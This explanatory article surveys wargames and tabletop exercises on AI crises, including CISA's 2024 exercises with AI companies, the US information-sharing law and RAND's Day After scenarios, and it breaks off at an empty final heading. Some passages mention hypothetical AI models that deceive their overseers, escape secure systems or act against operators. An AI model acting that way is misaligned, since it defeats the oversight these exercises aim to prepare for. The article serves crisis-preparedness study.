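# Wargames and tabletop exercises on advanced AI for developers and government officials

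## What these exercises are and why developers and officials hold them

In wargames and tabletop exercises on advanced AI, people play roles in a fictional AI crisis, or a fictional race to build more capable AI, and decide what to do as it unfolds. The players are typically government officials, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Research institutes, government agencies and nonprofits have organised these exercises since about 2020. In one scenario, a company might announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Another might involve loss of control, in which AI agents act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them.

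The companies that build the most capable models, known as developers or labs, matter more in these scenarios than private firms usually do in a security crisis, because the trouble often starts inside one of them. Yet an exercise can take place without a developer present, with someone else speaking for it. Much of what developers and officials can learn from an exercise depends on whether developers made their own decisions in it or only appeared as characters in the story.

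### The kinds of exercise and their parts

The standard US vocabulary for these exercises comes from emergency management. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), separates operations-based exercises, such as drills, from discussion-based ones (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games). In a tabletop exercise (TTX), a facilitator presents a scenario and a list of problems, and the players talk through what they would do. A game adds rules and often a second team, and its consequences may be scripted or may depend on the players' choices.

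"Wargame" is a looser term. Connections UK, a network of professional wargamers, considers the search for an all-purpose definition essentially fruitless. NATO requires three elements: players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback on the results of those decisions. Peter Perla's definition, quoted in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, excludes real forces and has players on opposing sides whose decisions alter the sequence of events. The opposing or competing sides distinguish a wargame from a discussion of a common problem. An event can be both a tabletop exercise and a wargame, and organisers use the names loosely.

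These exercises have much the same parts everywhere. Players take roles and make decisions, facilitators keep the exercise moving, and observers watch. A run is one playing of the exercise with one group. It consists of turns, each usually made up of a briefing, a discussion and a decision. During a turn the organisers may give the players an inject, which is a new piece of information such as a news report or a call from a foreign minister. Adjudication is the process of settling what follows from the players' choices. In free adjudication an umpire uses judgment, in rigid adjudication rules or dice decide, in semi-rigid adjudication the two are mixed, and in consensual adjudication the players agree on the result among themselves. Games with role play tend towards free or consensual adjudication, according to an excerpt from the British *Defence wargaming handbook* (2017). The outcome of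 an exercise that is mostly role play can therefore depend a good deal on the adjudicator's own view of AI.

A short debriefing, called the "hot wash", follows the exercise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) has facilitators ask what went well, which gaps need attention and what the next steps are. The organisers then write an after-action report. In FEMA's system, the report comes with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions, each with a responsible party and a timeline.

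*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario that could be used for a turn in one of these exercises, though it was written for analysis, not play. A company is using its newest model for AI research, and progress is about ten times faster than before. Internal tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and the safety teams fear that it may break out of the company's secure systems. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact.

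Suppose one team plays the company's leadership and another a group of national security officials. The company's team sees the test results. The officials receive a single inject, a report that an anonymous employee has told an agency that something is wrong. Both teams have twenty minutes. The course slides *Wargaming for Security Analysis* split a move into five steps (action, argument, counter, adjudication, narration). In their move, the officials might demand the test results and argue that the company has cooperated before. The company's players might counter that no law compels them to hand anything over. The adjudicator might then rule that the company sends a two-page summary after two days. The narration would open the next turn on that day, with the model still running and a journalist on the phone.

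### What playing adds to talking

The officials in that turn acted without knowing what the tests had found, and the company acted without knowing that one of its employees had called. A briefing would have given both the same information. FEMA describes a seminar as lecture-based, with little interaction, and a workshop as a meeting in which a group builds a product or reaches consensus. At a roundtable, a participant can defend a position without facing its consequences. A game makes participants act on partial information and deal with the results in the next turn. They also face opponents who may try moves they had not considered. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that no analyst can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him".

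The RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked chiefly for the US Air Force, produced some early evidence that playing through a conflict differs from talking about it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs two rival Cold War games that RAND staff built in the mid-1950s. In the mathematicians' version, each country had an economy of five commodities, and a table set the effects of a hydrogen bomb. A first strike destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of its population. Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a made-up Middle East, then occupied both countries.

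The social scientists wanted a game that more closely resembled government. Their players submitted written moves to a referee, who could reject a move as infeasible or leak part of it, or a false version of it, to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. Players never used nuclear weapons in this game. W. P. Davison of RAND noted in 1958 that people who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom usually became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

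Emery attributes the caution of the second game's players to the game's realism and the weight they felt. That is plausible, but the two games had different players and rules, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. Emery also lists weak buy-in as one possible reason the players in the mathematicians' game were so quick to bomb. The comparison is better evidence that a game's design affects how people play than that cautious players would be equally cautious in office.

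### The gap between companies and governments

An AI emergency would call for knowledge and powers that no single party has. The developer knows what its models can do, what its tests found and when. Officials hold legal powers, intelligence about foreign states, and responsibility for the public. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise but lack both national security expertise and a commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. Egan and her co-authors contrast this with nuclear technology, where government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the work. By their figures, private firms own almost 94% of the computing capacity in the United States. The government relies largely on voluntary commitments for what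 it learns from AI developers, and they expect these commitments to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose by being open.

They recommend regular tabletop exercises with government, companies and nonprofits as part of incident response, so that the people who would handle an incident already know one another. To get information from companies, they instead propose whistleblower protections and a plan, prepared in advance, for mandatory testing and information sharing if voluntary measures fail. Wasil and colleagues likewise list emergency drills alongside regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline and auditors inside the companies. It seems right not to rely on exercises for this information. An exercise can show officials what information they would need and whom to ask for it, but it will rarely supply that information, since a developer can keep its real test results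 out of an invented scenario.

Governments also hold these exercises because they are uncertain how AI will develop. They commonly rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the greatest expected harm. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that this method fails for AI because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They propose that a government assemble a library of varied scenarios and rate each of its capabilities against each scenario. The scenarios must be plausible, but nobody needs to agree on how probable they are. This approach also implies that a single scenario, however well staged, covers only a small part of what could happen.

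### Four purposes

Organisers hold exercises to explore a poorly understood problem, to test a plan, to train the people who would carry it out, or to persuade and educate people who have not thought much about the subject. Goldhamer and Speier, who had helped to design the social scientists' game at RAND, already claimed three similar uses for it in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959): education, testing a strategy before it is used, and finding problems for further research. NATO now sorts wargames into two broad types, learning and analytical.

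These purposes call for different designs. Exploration needs an open question and room for players to do something unforeseen. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to yield topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often yield specific hypotheses. A test needs a written plan, such as an incident playbook that sets out who does what, and a way to tell whether the plan failed. The test is stronger if the organisers can repeat it. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, wanted crisis games to serve research, which required a record of the play and a design that let them change a key variable and run the game again. Traditional political-military games typically had neither.

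An exercise meant for training needs the actual job-holders to attend, preferably more than once, and someone has to know what good performance looks like. For AI emergencies, often nobody does yet. In an exercise meant to persuade, who attends matters most. Senior people can spare only an afternoon, which leaves time for few turns, and an organiser who wants them to leave worried has a motive to write a scenario that ends badly.

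One exercise may serve two of these purposes, such as exploring a problem and educating the participants, but four is too many. The fact that an exercise alarmed ministers is poor evidence that a plan works, and an exercise that follows an agency's playbook step by step will seldom reveal a problem the playbook's writers had not thought of. *Games Without Frontiers* warns of a related failure, in which a military launches a game only to validate a strategy it has already chosen. Success at one purpose also does not guarantee success at another. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty recalls that high-profile pandemic games in the years before COVID-19 often predicted both the course of events and the policy hurdles but failed to bring about preparedness.

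### Policy gaming before AI

Military wargames are much older than political ones; the US Naval War College gamed a war with Japan throughout the years between the world wars. Political crises became a regular subject with RAND's games of the 1950s. RAND's social scientists ran their game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior State Department officers joined the last round, which took up nearly all the players' time for a month. One of them was so impressed that by 1958 the department was considering the method for its own training institute. Davison introduced it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Emery cites a study by Reid Pauly of 26 such games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included diplomats, military officials and civilian strategists. Players used nuclear weapons in two of the games.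 By 1964, Averch and Lavin were comparing decisions in games with those in real crises in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*. The method has since spread well beyond war. In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, ran five exercises about an authoritarian president, with 175 participants. An online forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, proposed these as a model for exercises with government and industry, and commenters replied that at least two such efforts were under way. RAND has also begun running exercises on AI crises, using a format called the Day After.

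### Player, adviser or character

In an AI exercise, a developer can make decisions as a player, advise the players, or be played by someone else. RAND's April 1956 round included all three roles. Jeffrey Kitchen of the State Department helped make decisions on the United States team. Consultants, including the physicists Herman Kahn and Arnold Kramish, answered questions beyond the players' expertise but made no decisions. The American diplomat Edward Page Jr. and two RAND analysts played the Soviet Union, with no Soviet citizen on the team.

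A developer's employees can be players who make the company's decisions. Officials then learn what those employees would do, or at least what they are willing to do in front of officials. Employees can also attend as advisers or observers, who can make the exercise more accurate by correcting technical mistakes, but this doesn't test the company's judgment. Alternatively, an official, academic or facilitator can play the developer, or it can appear only through injects, which in FEMA's definition represent "non-playing entities". The record then shows how other people expect a developer to behave. Emery raises the same doubt about the RAND team's portrayal of communists as patient and calculating, which may have been a projection of American beliefs. Referees are only a partial safeguard. RAND's could strike out moves that a real government would be unable to make, but an adjudicator needs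 to know how an AI company works to do the same for one.

A participant's role in an exercise can also differ from their real job. FEMA's definition of a player assumes someone who discusses or performs their regular role, as when a duty officer plays a duty officer, but many policy games don't work this way. Page was an American official who played the Soviets, and in the Brennan Center's exercises former governors, former cabinet members and retired generals, among others, stood in for people in office. Likewise, an employee of an AI company may play a defence minister while a professor plays the head of the company. A list of participants that includes people from industry therefore doesn't show who made the developer's decisions, which is the main point.

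## The US cybersecurity agency's two exercises with AI companies, 2024

In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents. Employees of AI companies talked through what their own company would do, and officials did the same for their own agencies. CISA wanted to write a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, and it used the first exercise to gather material and the second to test a draft. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which plans cyber defence with private firms, ran both exercises.

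### The first exercise

The first exercise, on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 AI experts. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Justice attended. CISA also named 13 participating companies, including Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. Officials from other countries also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*.

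OpenAI was the only one of the 13 named companies whose main business is building frontier models. Five of the others, including Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, sell security products. CISA's list ends with unnamed "other leading technology firms", so Anthropic, Google or Meta may also have taken part. The companies' comments in CISA's press release suggest which employees they considered relevant. OpenAI's and Scale AI's comments came from their heads of security, and Microsoft's came from its chief cybersecurity adviser. These people would deal with a break-in but would not normally decide whether to stop training a model or withdraw it from the market.

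The scenario was a cyberattack on a system that uses AI. Sandy Reback of Palo Alto Networks described it as "the compromise of a critical AI system", and Clayton Romans, who led the JCDC at CISA, told Axios that it dealt with "threats we are seeing now". Axios reported that CISA had not disclosed the incident itself, but CISA did publish the scenario document. In its notice *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, WaterISAC, the organisation through which US water utilities share security information, encouraged members to use the document in their own exercises.

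The document has three modules, with injects, discussion questions and "desired discussion outcomes". In a module of this kind, the facilitator steers the players' answers towards the points that the organisers want them to reach. The modules together made up what CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* calls a multistage AI incident. That page gives four objectives for the series:

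- explore what information organisations could share when an incident involves an AI-enabled system
- examine how companies respond to an incident with several stages
- find weaknesses in the response plans of companies and government, during the incident and after it
- assess what the government, industry and international participants each need from the others.

All four concern procedure. A player from OpenAI would have had to say whom the company would call, what it would tell them and what it would want in return. There was apparently no opposing team, and the modules and their outcomes were written in advance. The players' answers can therefore have had little effect on what happened next, so this was not a wargame. With three modules in four hours, each had at most 80 minutes, or about a minute and a half per person with 50 people in the room. That is enough time to compare procedures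 but not to follow up an unexpected answer.

Romans told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies in an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at Palo Alto Networks who took part, said it had also helped identify possible new threats. The contacts may well be more valuable, because officials can look up a known threat during an emergency but would struggle to find the right person at a developer if they had never met anyone there.

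### A participant's doubts

In *Thoughts*, a participant who blogs as josephtlucas praised how CISA ran its exercise and wanted more of them, but found "information sharing" too broad a problem. The post argues that organisations may already have the channels they need and stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. A group that includes everyone puts a company together with its customers, suppliers and competitors. Government agencies are just as varied, since the Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions, powers and data. The post therefore calls for much more specific rules about who shares what with whom, instead of a single protocol for all members.

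This seems right, but an exercise is a poor way to settle it. A company risks nothing by being open about an invented incident. In a real one, the same disclosure could reach a competitor, a customer with grounds to sue, or a prosecutor. Players can describe their company's procedure honestly and still be wrong about what its lawyers would allow during a real incident.

The post's author also asked whether an "AI security incident" differs from any other security incident. The author's first impression was that AI is a technique that many fields will adopt, and that existing processes in cybersecurity, health care and finance can cope, even with a faster pace. This view is reasonable for the kind of incident that CISA staged, because responders still have to detect an intruder, contain the damage and restore the system, whether or not it contains a model.

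### The second exercise and the playbook

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024. The simulated incident affected the financial services sector. As CISA had announced in June, companies that build AI into critical infrastructure joined the AI companies, and together they tested a draft of the playbook. Including them made the exercise more realistic, because a bank may notice that something is wrong before the developer does, even though the developer knows far more about the model. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably the larger.

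The playbook came out in January 2025, slightly later than the end-of-year date that CISA had announced. Its title had changed from *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook* to *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It addresses companies that develop, provide or adopt AI, and its main instructions are these:

| Question | The playbook's approach |
|---|---|
| What should a company report? | Incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, in enough detail for others to act on |
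| To whom? | CISA, through the JCDC |
| When? | Proactively; sharing is voluntary |
| What happens next? | The playbook explains the actions that CISA may take with the information |

CISA presents the playbook as guidance. It imposes no duties, so a company that doesn't share an incident is not in breach of it. According to Cisco, whose employees took part in the exercises, the playbook also gives guidance to Sector Risk Management Agencies, the federal bodies responsible for particular parts of the economy, such as the Treasury for financial services.

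It is unclear how much of the playbook came from the exercises. CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, said that the participants' insights had shaped it, and Cisco says that the second exercise made it practical. The playbook's main subjects match the exercises' objectives, but this may only show that the same people planned both, since CISA had announced the playbook and its purpose by the day after the first exercise. A change that CISA made to the draft because something went wrong in the September exercise would be better evidence.

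In September 2025, CISA's page on the series had only one document to download, the scenario of the first exercise. It had no scenario for the second exercise, no draft of the playbook and no after-action report on either event. CISA does publish such reports for other exercises. In the same month as the San Francisco exercise, it released one on a large cyber exercise, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). Companies may speak more freely if they know no report will follow, and that would be a fair reason to keep the AI exercises private. But without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the draft playbook passed its test, or what would have counted as failing.

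### What the exercises left out

Both exercises treated an AI incident as a cyber incident, although CISA said it wanted to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". In that kind of incident, somebody attacks a system, the company that owns it is a victim, and the government wants to help. The participants all have the same aim, and the main difficulty is getting information to the right person quickly enough.

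The situation is very different if the danger comes from the model. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a model may soon deceive its overseers. The source of the risk is the company rather than an intruder, and the company could lose months of work or its lead over competitors by telling the government. Officials might be thinking about stopping the project rather than assisting it. The great strength of CISA's exercises is that real developers took part, but the exercises give little idea of how those developers would behave in such a case. The view that existing processes will cope is also much less convincing here, because those processes assume that the company wants the incident to end and has no reason to hide it.

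### The legal protection for companies that share

A playbook that asks companies to volunteer damaging information depends on what the law allows others to do with that information. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency but is separate from it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act set up a system for the government to collect and distribute information about threats, and it allows companies to share such information with the government and each other.

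Companies that follow the Act's rules have a safe harbour from civil liability, so a customer cannot easily sue them for sharing information. An antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange warnings, for example when the same attackers are targeting two AI developers. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* also lists confidential treatment and the protection of attorney-client privilege, which means a company can share information without losing the secrecy of its legal advice.

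These protections apply to what MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* calls "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The traces left by a hacker who tried to steal a model would fit the first category. It is much less clear that an internal test showing that a model misleads its developers would fit. The Act therefore has roughly the same limit as the exercises.

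The Act has also been unreliable. Its ten-year term ended less than nine months after CISA published the playbook, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. The renewal dates come from Wiley Connect, MeriTalk and JD Supra's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
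| Several days before 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to 30 September 2025 |
| October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

During the first lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that legal and reputational risks had grown, especially for companies sharing with other companies. Congress later backdated the protection, but a company lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to report an incident could not have counted on that. An exercise could usefully have included this problem, because neither the 2024 players nor the playbook's readers could make much use of a sharing procedure if their lawyers advised against sharing.

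A long renewal of the Act has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House has put a renewal to 2035 into its annual defence bill, together with a legal definition of AI. On 1 November 2026, thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders in a letter to keep the renewal. In early December the Act was days from expiring again. Congress was negotiating another stopgap funding law, to run into late March, as The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported. The previous stopgap had also extended the Act, so the new one was an obvious but uncertain way to avoid a third lapse.

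### From voluntary to mandatory reporting

The government is also preparing to require some of what the playbook only requests. A rule implementing a 2022 law on incident reporting would require companies in 16 critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA had sent the final rule for White House review by 1 October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule would probably cover the large AI developers.

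The rule is much more definite than the playbook about when to report. But it applies to a company that experiences an incident, and the incident must involve somebody jeopardising an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. If one developer's AI agent broke into another company's network, the victim would clearly have to report it, but it is less clear whether the developer would. If a model deceived its overseers without breaking into anything, the rule might not apply.

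### The agency since 2025

CISA promised in January 2025 to update the playbook regularly. Eight months later, its page on the exercises still said that it "will incorporate lessons learned" into a playbook that it had already published. This is a small sign that the agency may not have been paying close attention. CISA has since lost much of its staff, and in October 2026 it was still recovering from the cuts, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*.

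Other bodies now do some of the work that the JCDC began in 2024. The Treasury has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies look for software vulnerabilities and fix them quickly. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say that Gold Eagle depends on the protections of the 2015 Act, and that the administration has said so too. CISA has also created ANCHOR-CI, a new framework of councils for government and industry. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) traces it to an older advisory council, not to the JCDC. The JCDC's remaining role in AI incidents is unclear.

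Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one bill that would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would determine the causes of major incidents but could not regulate or punish anyone. Another bill would let CISA recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories for a trial period. The board could provide a public account of what companies and officials did in a real incident, which the 2024 exercises did not.

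CISA's page listed only the two AI exercises in September 2025, and it is unclear whether the agency has held a third. In October 2026 it issued a strategy that includes a plan to modernise its exercises with advanced analytics and more cooperation between sectors, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. The agency has given itself 180 days to say how it will carry out the strategy.

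## RAND's exercises on a company that claims AGI and asks Washington for help

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, an American company tells Washington that it has built AGI and asks for support. The players act as officials who must advise the President on how to respond. Unlike CISA's exercises, in which real companies explained how they would handle a break-in, this one has only government roles, and the crisis comes from the company's own success. RAND ran the scenario six times, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) presents the results. It is the first report from a larger series, also called Infinite Potential, which adapts a method RAND developed for nuclear crises at the end of the Cold War.

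### The Day After method

The historian Daniel Bessner, quoted in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, considers political gaming the "most lasting contribution" of RAND's social scientists. Their games of the 1950s had a Soviet team and a referee, but the Day After method has neither. The method comes from *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), a study for the US Air Force of how the people who prepare defence policy in Washington would think about the spread of nuclear weapons.

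The researchers considered several methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, and the answers would have depended heavily on the wording. The researchers also considered a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, but rejected it because each game might have developed differently, making the groups hard to compare, and because running it would have distracted them from watching the players.

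Instead, they gave groups of six to 12 people a hypothetical crisis and asked each group to act as the President's advisers just before he met his National Security Council. Each exercise had three steps, and at every step the group wrote the President a decision memo:

1. On "the day of", something critical changed in the nuclear status quo.
2. On "the day after", somebody had used nuclear weapons.
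3. The exercise then went back months or years to "the day before", and the group considered which policies might prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

By the third step, the players had already failed to prevent a particular disaster, so they could discuss prevention with that failure in mind.

The 239 participants each took part in at least one of four scenarios, which ranged from the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal to a nuclear war in South Asia. The largest contingent, 39 people, came from RAND itself. Millot and his co-authors claimed no statistical relevance for the results, but they believed they had found the schools of thought that would dominate debate in Washington. Although the study was for the Air Force, many players argued that a large nuclear arsenal no longer gave the United States a net security benefit, and some wanted a serious look at "virtual abolition",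 in which the nuclear powers would keep only a handful of weapons. Exercises like this are good for collecting arguments but don't reliably measure how much support each one has, because that depends on whom the organisers invite.

### The Infinite Potential format

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format in detail. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee, the meeting of US cabinet-level security officials that prepares recommendations for the President. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the committee. The role play is light. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary, for example, speaks for the Treasury's interests but need not imitate any real secretary or even stick to the department's position.

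The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario says otherwise, players assume that technology, domestic politics and foreign relations are much as they are today, so they have to respond with existing laws and agencies.

Each exercise has two turns, and each turn begins with an expert who briefs the players and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences, and the players' fictional staff offer some courses of action. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it only moves in an unexpected direction. The facilitator ends by asking the players what they now think of their first answers. Some groups also work backwards to what the government could have done beforehand, a step that was required in the 1993 method and is now optional.

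The RAND team writes both turns in advance. This makes Infinite Potential a tabletop exercise, although RAND often calls its sessions games. The fixed script keeps the runs comparable, which was also the aim in 1993, but it also means that players never learn whether their advice in the first turn would have worked.

The short format has allowed RAND to run the exercises often. Around the time of the first report, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to 13 or 14 players per run. By August 2026, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* put the total number of runs in the hundreds. Other scenarios in the series cover rogue AI agents, a cyber surprise, an engineered virus and mass unemployment.

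### A list of what officials would want

RAND chose this design because Smith and colleagues expect the effects of AGI to be so large, and so uncertain in their details, that the US government is unlikely to handle them mainly through policies made in advance. They think policy will more probably develop in response to crises and incidents. Officials can still prepare for these, and it helps to know what they would lack when one came. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues more generally that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

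The exercises therefore address three questions: what the players were trying to work out, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks somebody needs to write. In each run, a dedicated notetaker records the answers, including those the discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched then compare the notes from several runs and draw up the lists for the after-action report.

Suppose a player asks whether the company's test results are reliable and nobody can answer. The notetaker might record the question as a key issue (whether the claim is true), then add a capability (a government team that can test a model within days) and a playbook (how that team gets access to the model), neither of which the player asked for.

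This involves a good deal of interpretation. A player who says "we need to know more" may want a new agency or may just be putting off a decision, and someone at RAND has to judge which. Players also don't have to give up part of a department's budget to get the testing team, so a long wish list doesn't show what officials would fund. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues suggest giving later groups a capability that earlier ones had asked for, or a draft playbook to criticise. The researchers could then see whether it changed the players' recommendations, which would be much better evidence of its value.

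Smith and colleagues address their suggestions to "the U.S. government or other actors" and, unlike a FEMA improvement plan, don't assign them to anyone. The 1993 study had the Air Force as its client, but RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI started the Robot Insurgency exercises on its own initiative, with money from RAND's operations and from donors such as Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn. Serving officials played in that scenario and may have taken some ideas back to their agencies, but none was given the job of carrying out the suggestions.

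### The Two Moonshots scenario

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, players receive reports from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US AI company asks for direct government support after its technology crosses a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI.

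In Girven's shorter account, China announces its programme, whereas in the report by Predd and colleagues the players learn of it from intelligence. The second version is harder because the players have to consider whether the intelligence agencies are right about China's decision, as well as whether China could meet its own deadline.

At this point nobody has been hurt and no system has failed. The players are under pressure only because they believe time is short, a belief based on what China's planners and one company's managers think their technology can do.

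### Whether to believe the company

The first finding Predd and colleagues list is about whether these technical claims were true. China's timetable implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the company said it had already achieved it. The players needed to judge both claims before they could recommend much else. They stressed that the government must understand frontier AI at home and abroad and build the capacity to keep up with it.

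The two claims call for different kinds of checking. Officials would have to judge the Chinese programme from intelligence. They could question the American company directly, but it wants their support and so has a reason to make its result sound important. The company would also choose which tests to show them, unless the government had people who could run others. Players in Smith and colleagues' scenario wanted a way to analyse AI models quickly and noted that most of the talent works in the private sector. An official might therefore need one developer's help to check the claims of another, probably a competitor.

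Even full access might not settle whether the company had built AGI. Some definitions require an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, while others emphasise how fast it could reach superhuman ability. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". In Two Moonshots, the players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. The government might have months to decide if the system matched a good human analyst, but only days if it could soon make itself far more capable.

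Officials in this position would probably do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether the model can break into well-defended networks without human help, whether it can do the work of the company's own researchers, and how many copies the company can run at once. The answers could change a decision even while experts still disagreed about the term "AGI".

### Money, energy and data

The players also debated what was holding AI companies back, and many of their proposals were meant to help them. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

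These forms of help differ in how quickly they work and how easily the government could withdraw them. It could pay in instalments and stop if the company broke its promises. Looser energy rules would also help the company's competitors, and new power stations might take longer to build than the year China had allowed itself. Classified data is the riskiest offer, because a model trained on secrets might reveal them to its users and the government could not easily remove them from the model afterwards.

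These measures are an odd answer to the company's request, if the players meant them as one. The company says it has already reached AGI, and extra capital and data are mainly what a developer needs to build the next model, though the company might still need electricity to run its model at scale or money to protect it from theft. The order of the turns may have encouraged this response. The players had already discussed a Chinese programme that might overtake the United States when the company appeared, so they were likely to see the company first as a contestant in that race. RAND could test this by giving some groups the company's request first, and each run would take two hours.

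The players also wanted a framework for dealings between the government and advanced AI developers that would create opportunities to collaborate as the technology grew more powerful. Girven adds that the framework should be scalable. RAND's summary of the findings doesn't include the terms, which are the difficult part. Someone would have to decide what a company must disclose before it receives any help, who may test the model, whether the government can delay its release, and what happens to the classified data if the two sides fall out.

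### Where the players split

The players disagreed about what AGI would do for the country that reached it first. This affected how seriously they considered measures that might speed up American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. They also disagreed about whether the greater danger was falling behind China or the technology itself. Predd and colleagues connect these beliefs with the advice that followed:

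| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| AGI gives a first-mover advantage | A more aggressive response, faster than the government's usual procedures allow |
| Falling behind China is the greater danger | Action to counter China's progress or speed up that of the United States |
| The risk to humanity is the greater danger | Giving up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with it |

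The exercise could not show which of these beliefs was right. The players probably held most of them before it began, so a committee with other members could have given the President different advice on the same facts. RAND's summary does not include the number of players on each side. As with the 1993 study, the findings are more useful for laying out the arguments than for predicting what a real committee would decide.

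The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Such an assessment would help, but it depends partly on how fast competitors could copy the achievement, which testing the company's model would not reveal.

Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured the most aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal processes. Those processes are slow partly because they give departments time to object. These players were also the readiest to believe the company, and their response would leave the least time to check its claim.

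Predd and Chessen have since returned to this kind of disagreement in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), written with three other researchers. They try to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They evidently think the division extends to the wider policy debate, beyond the people who attended the six runs.

### Who spoke for the company

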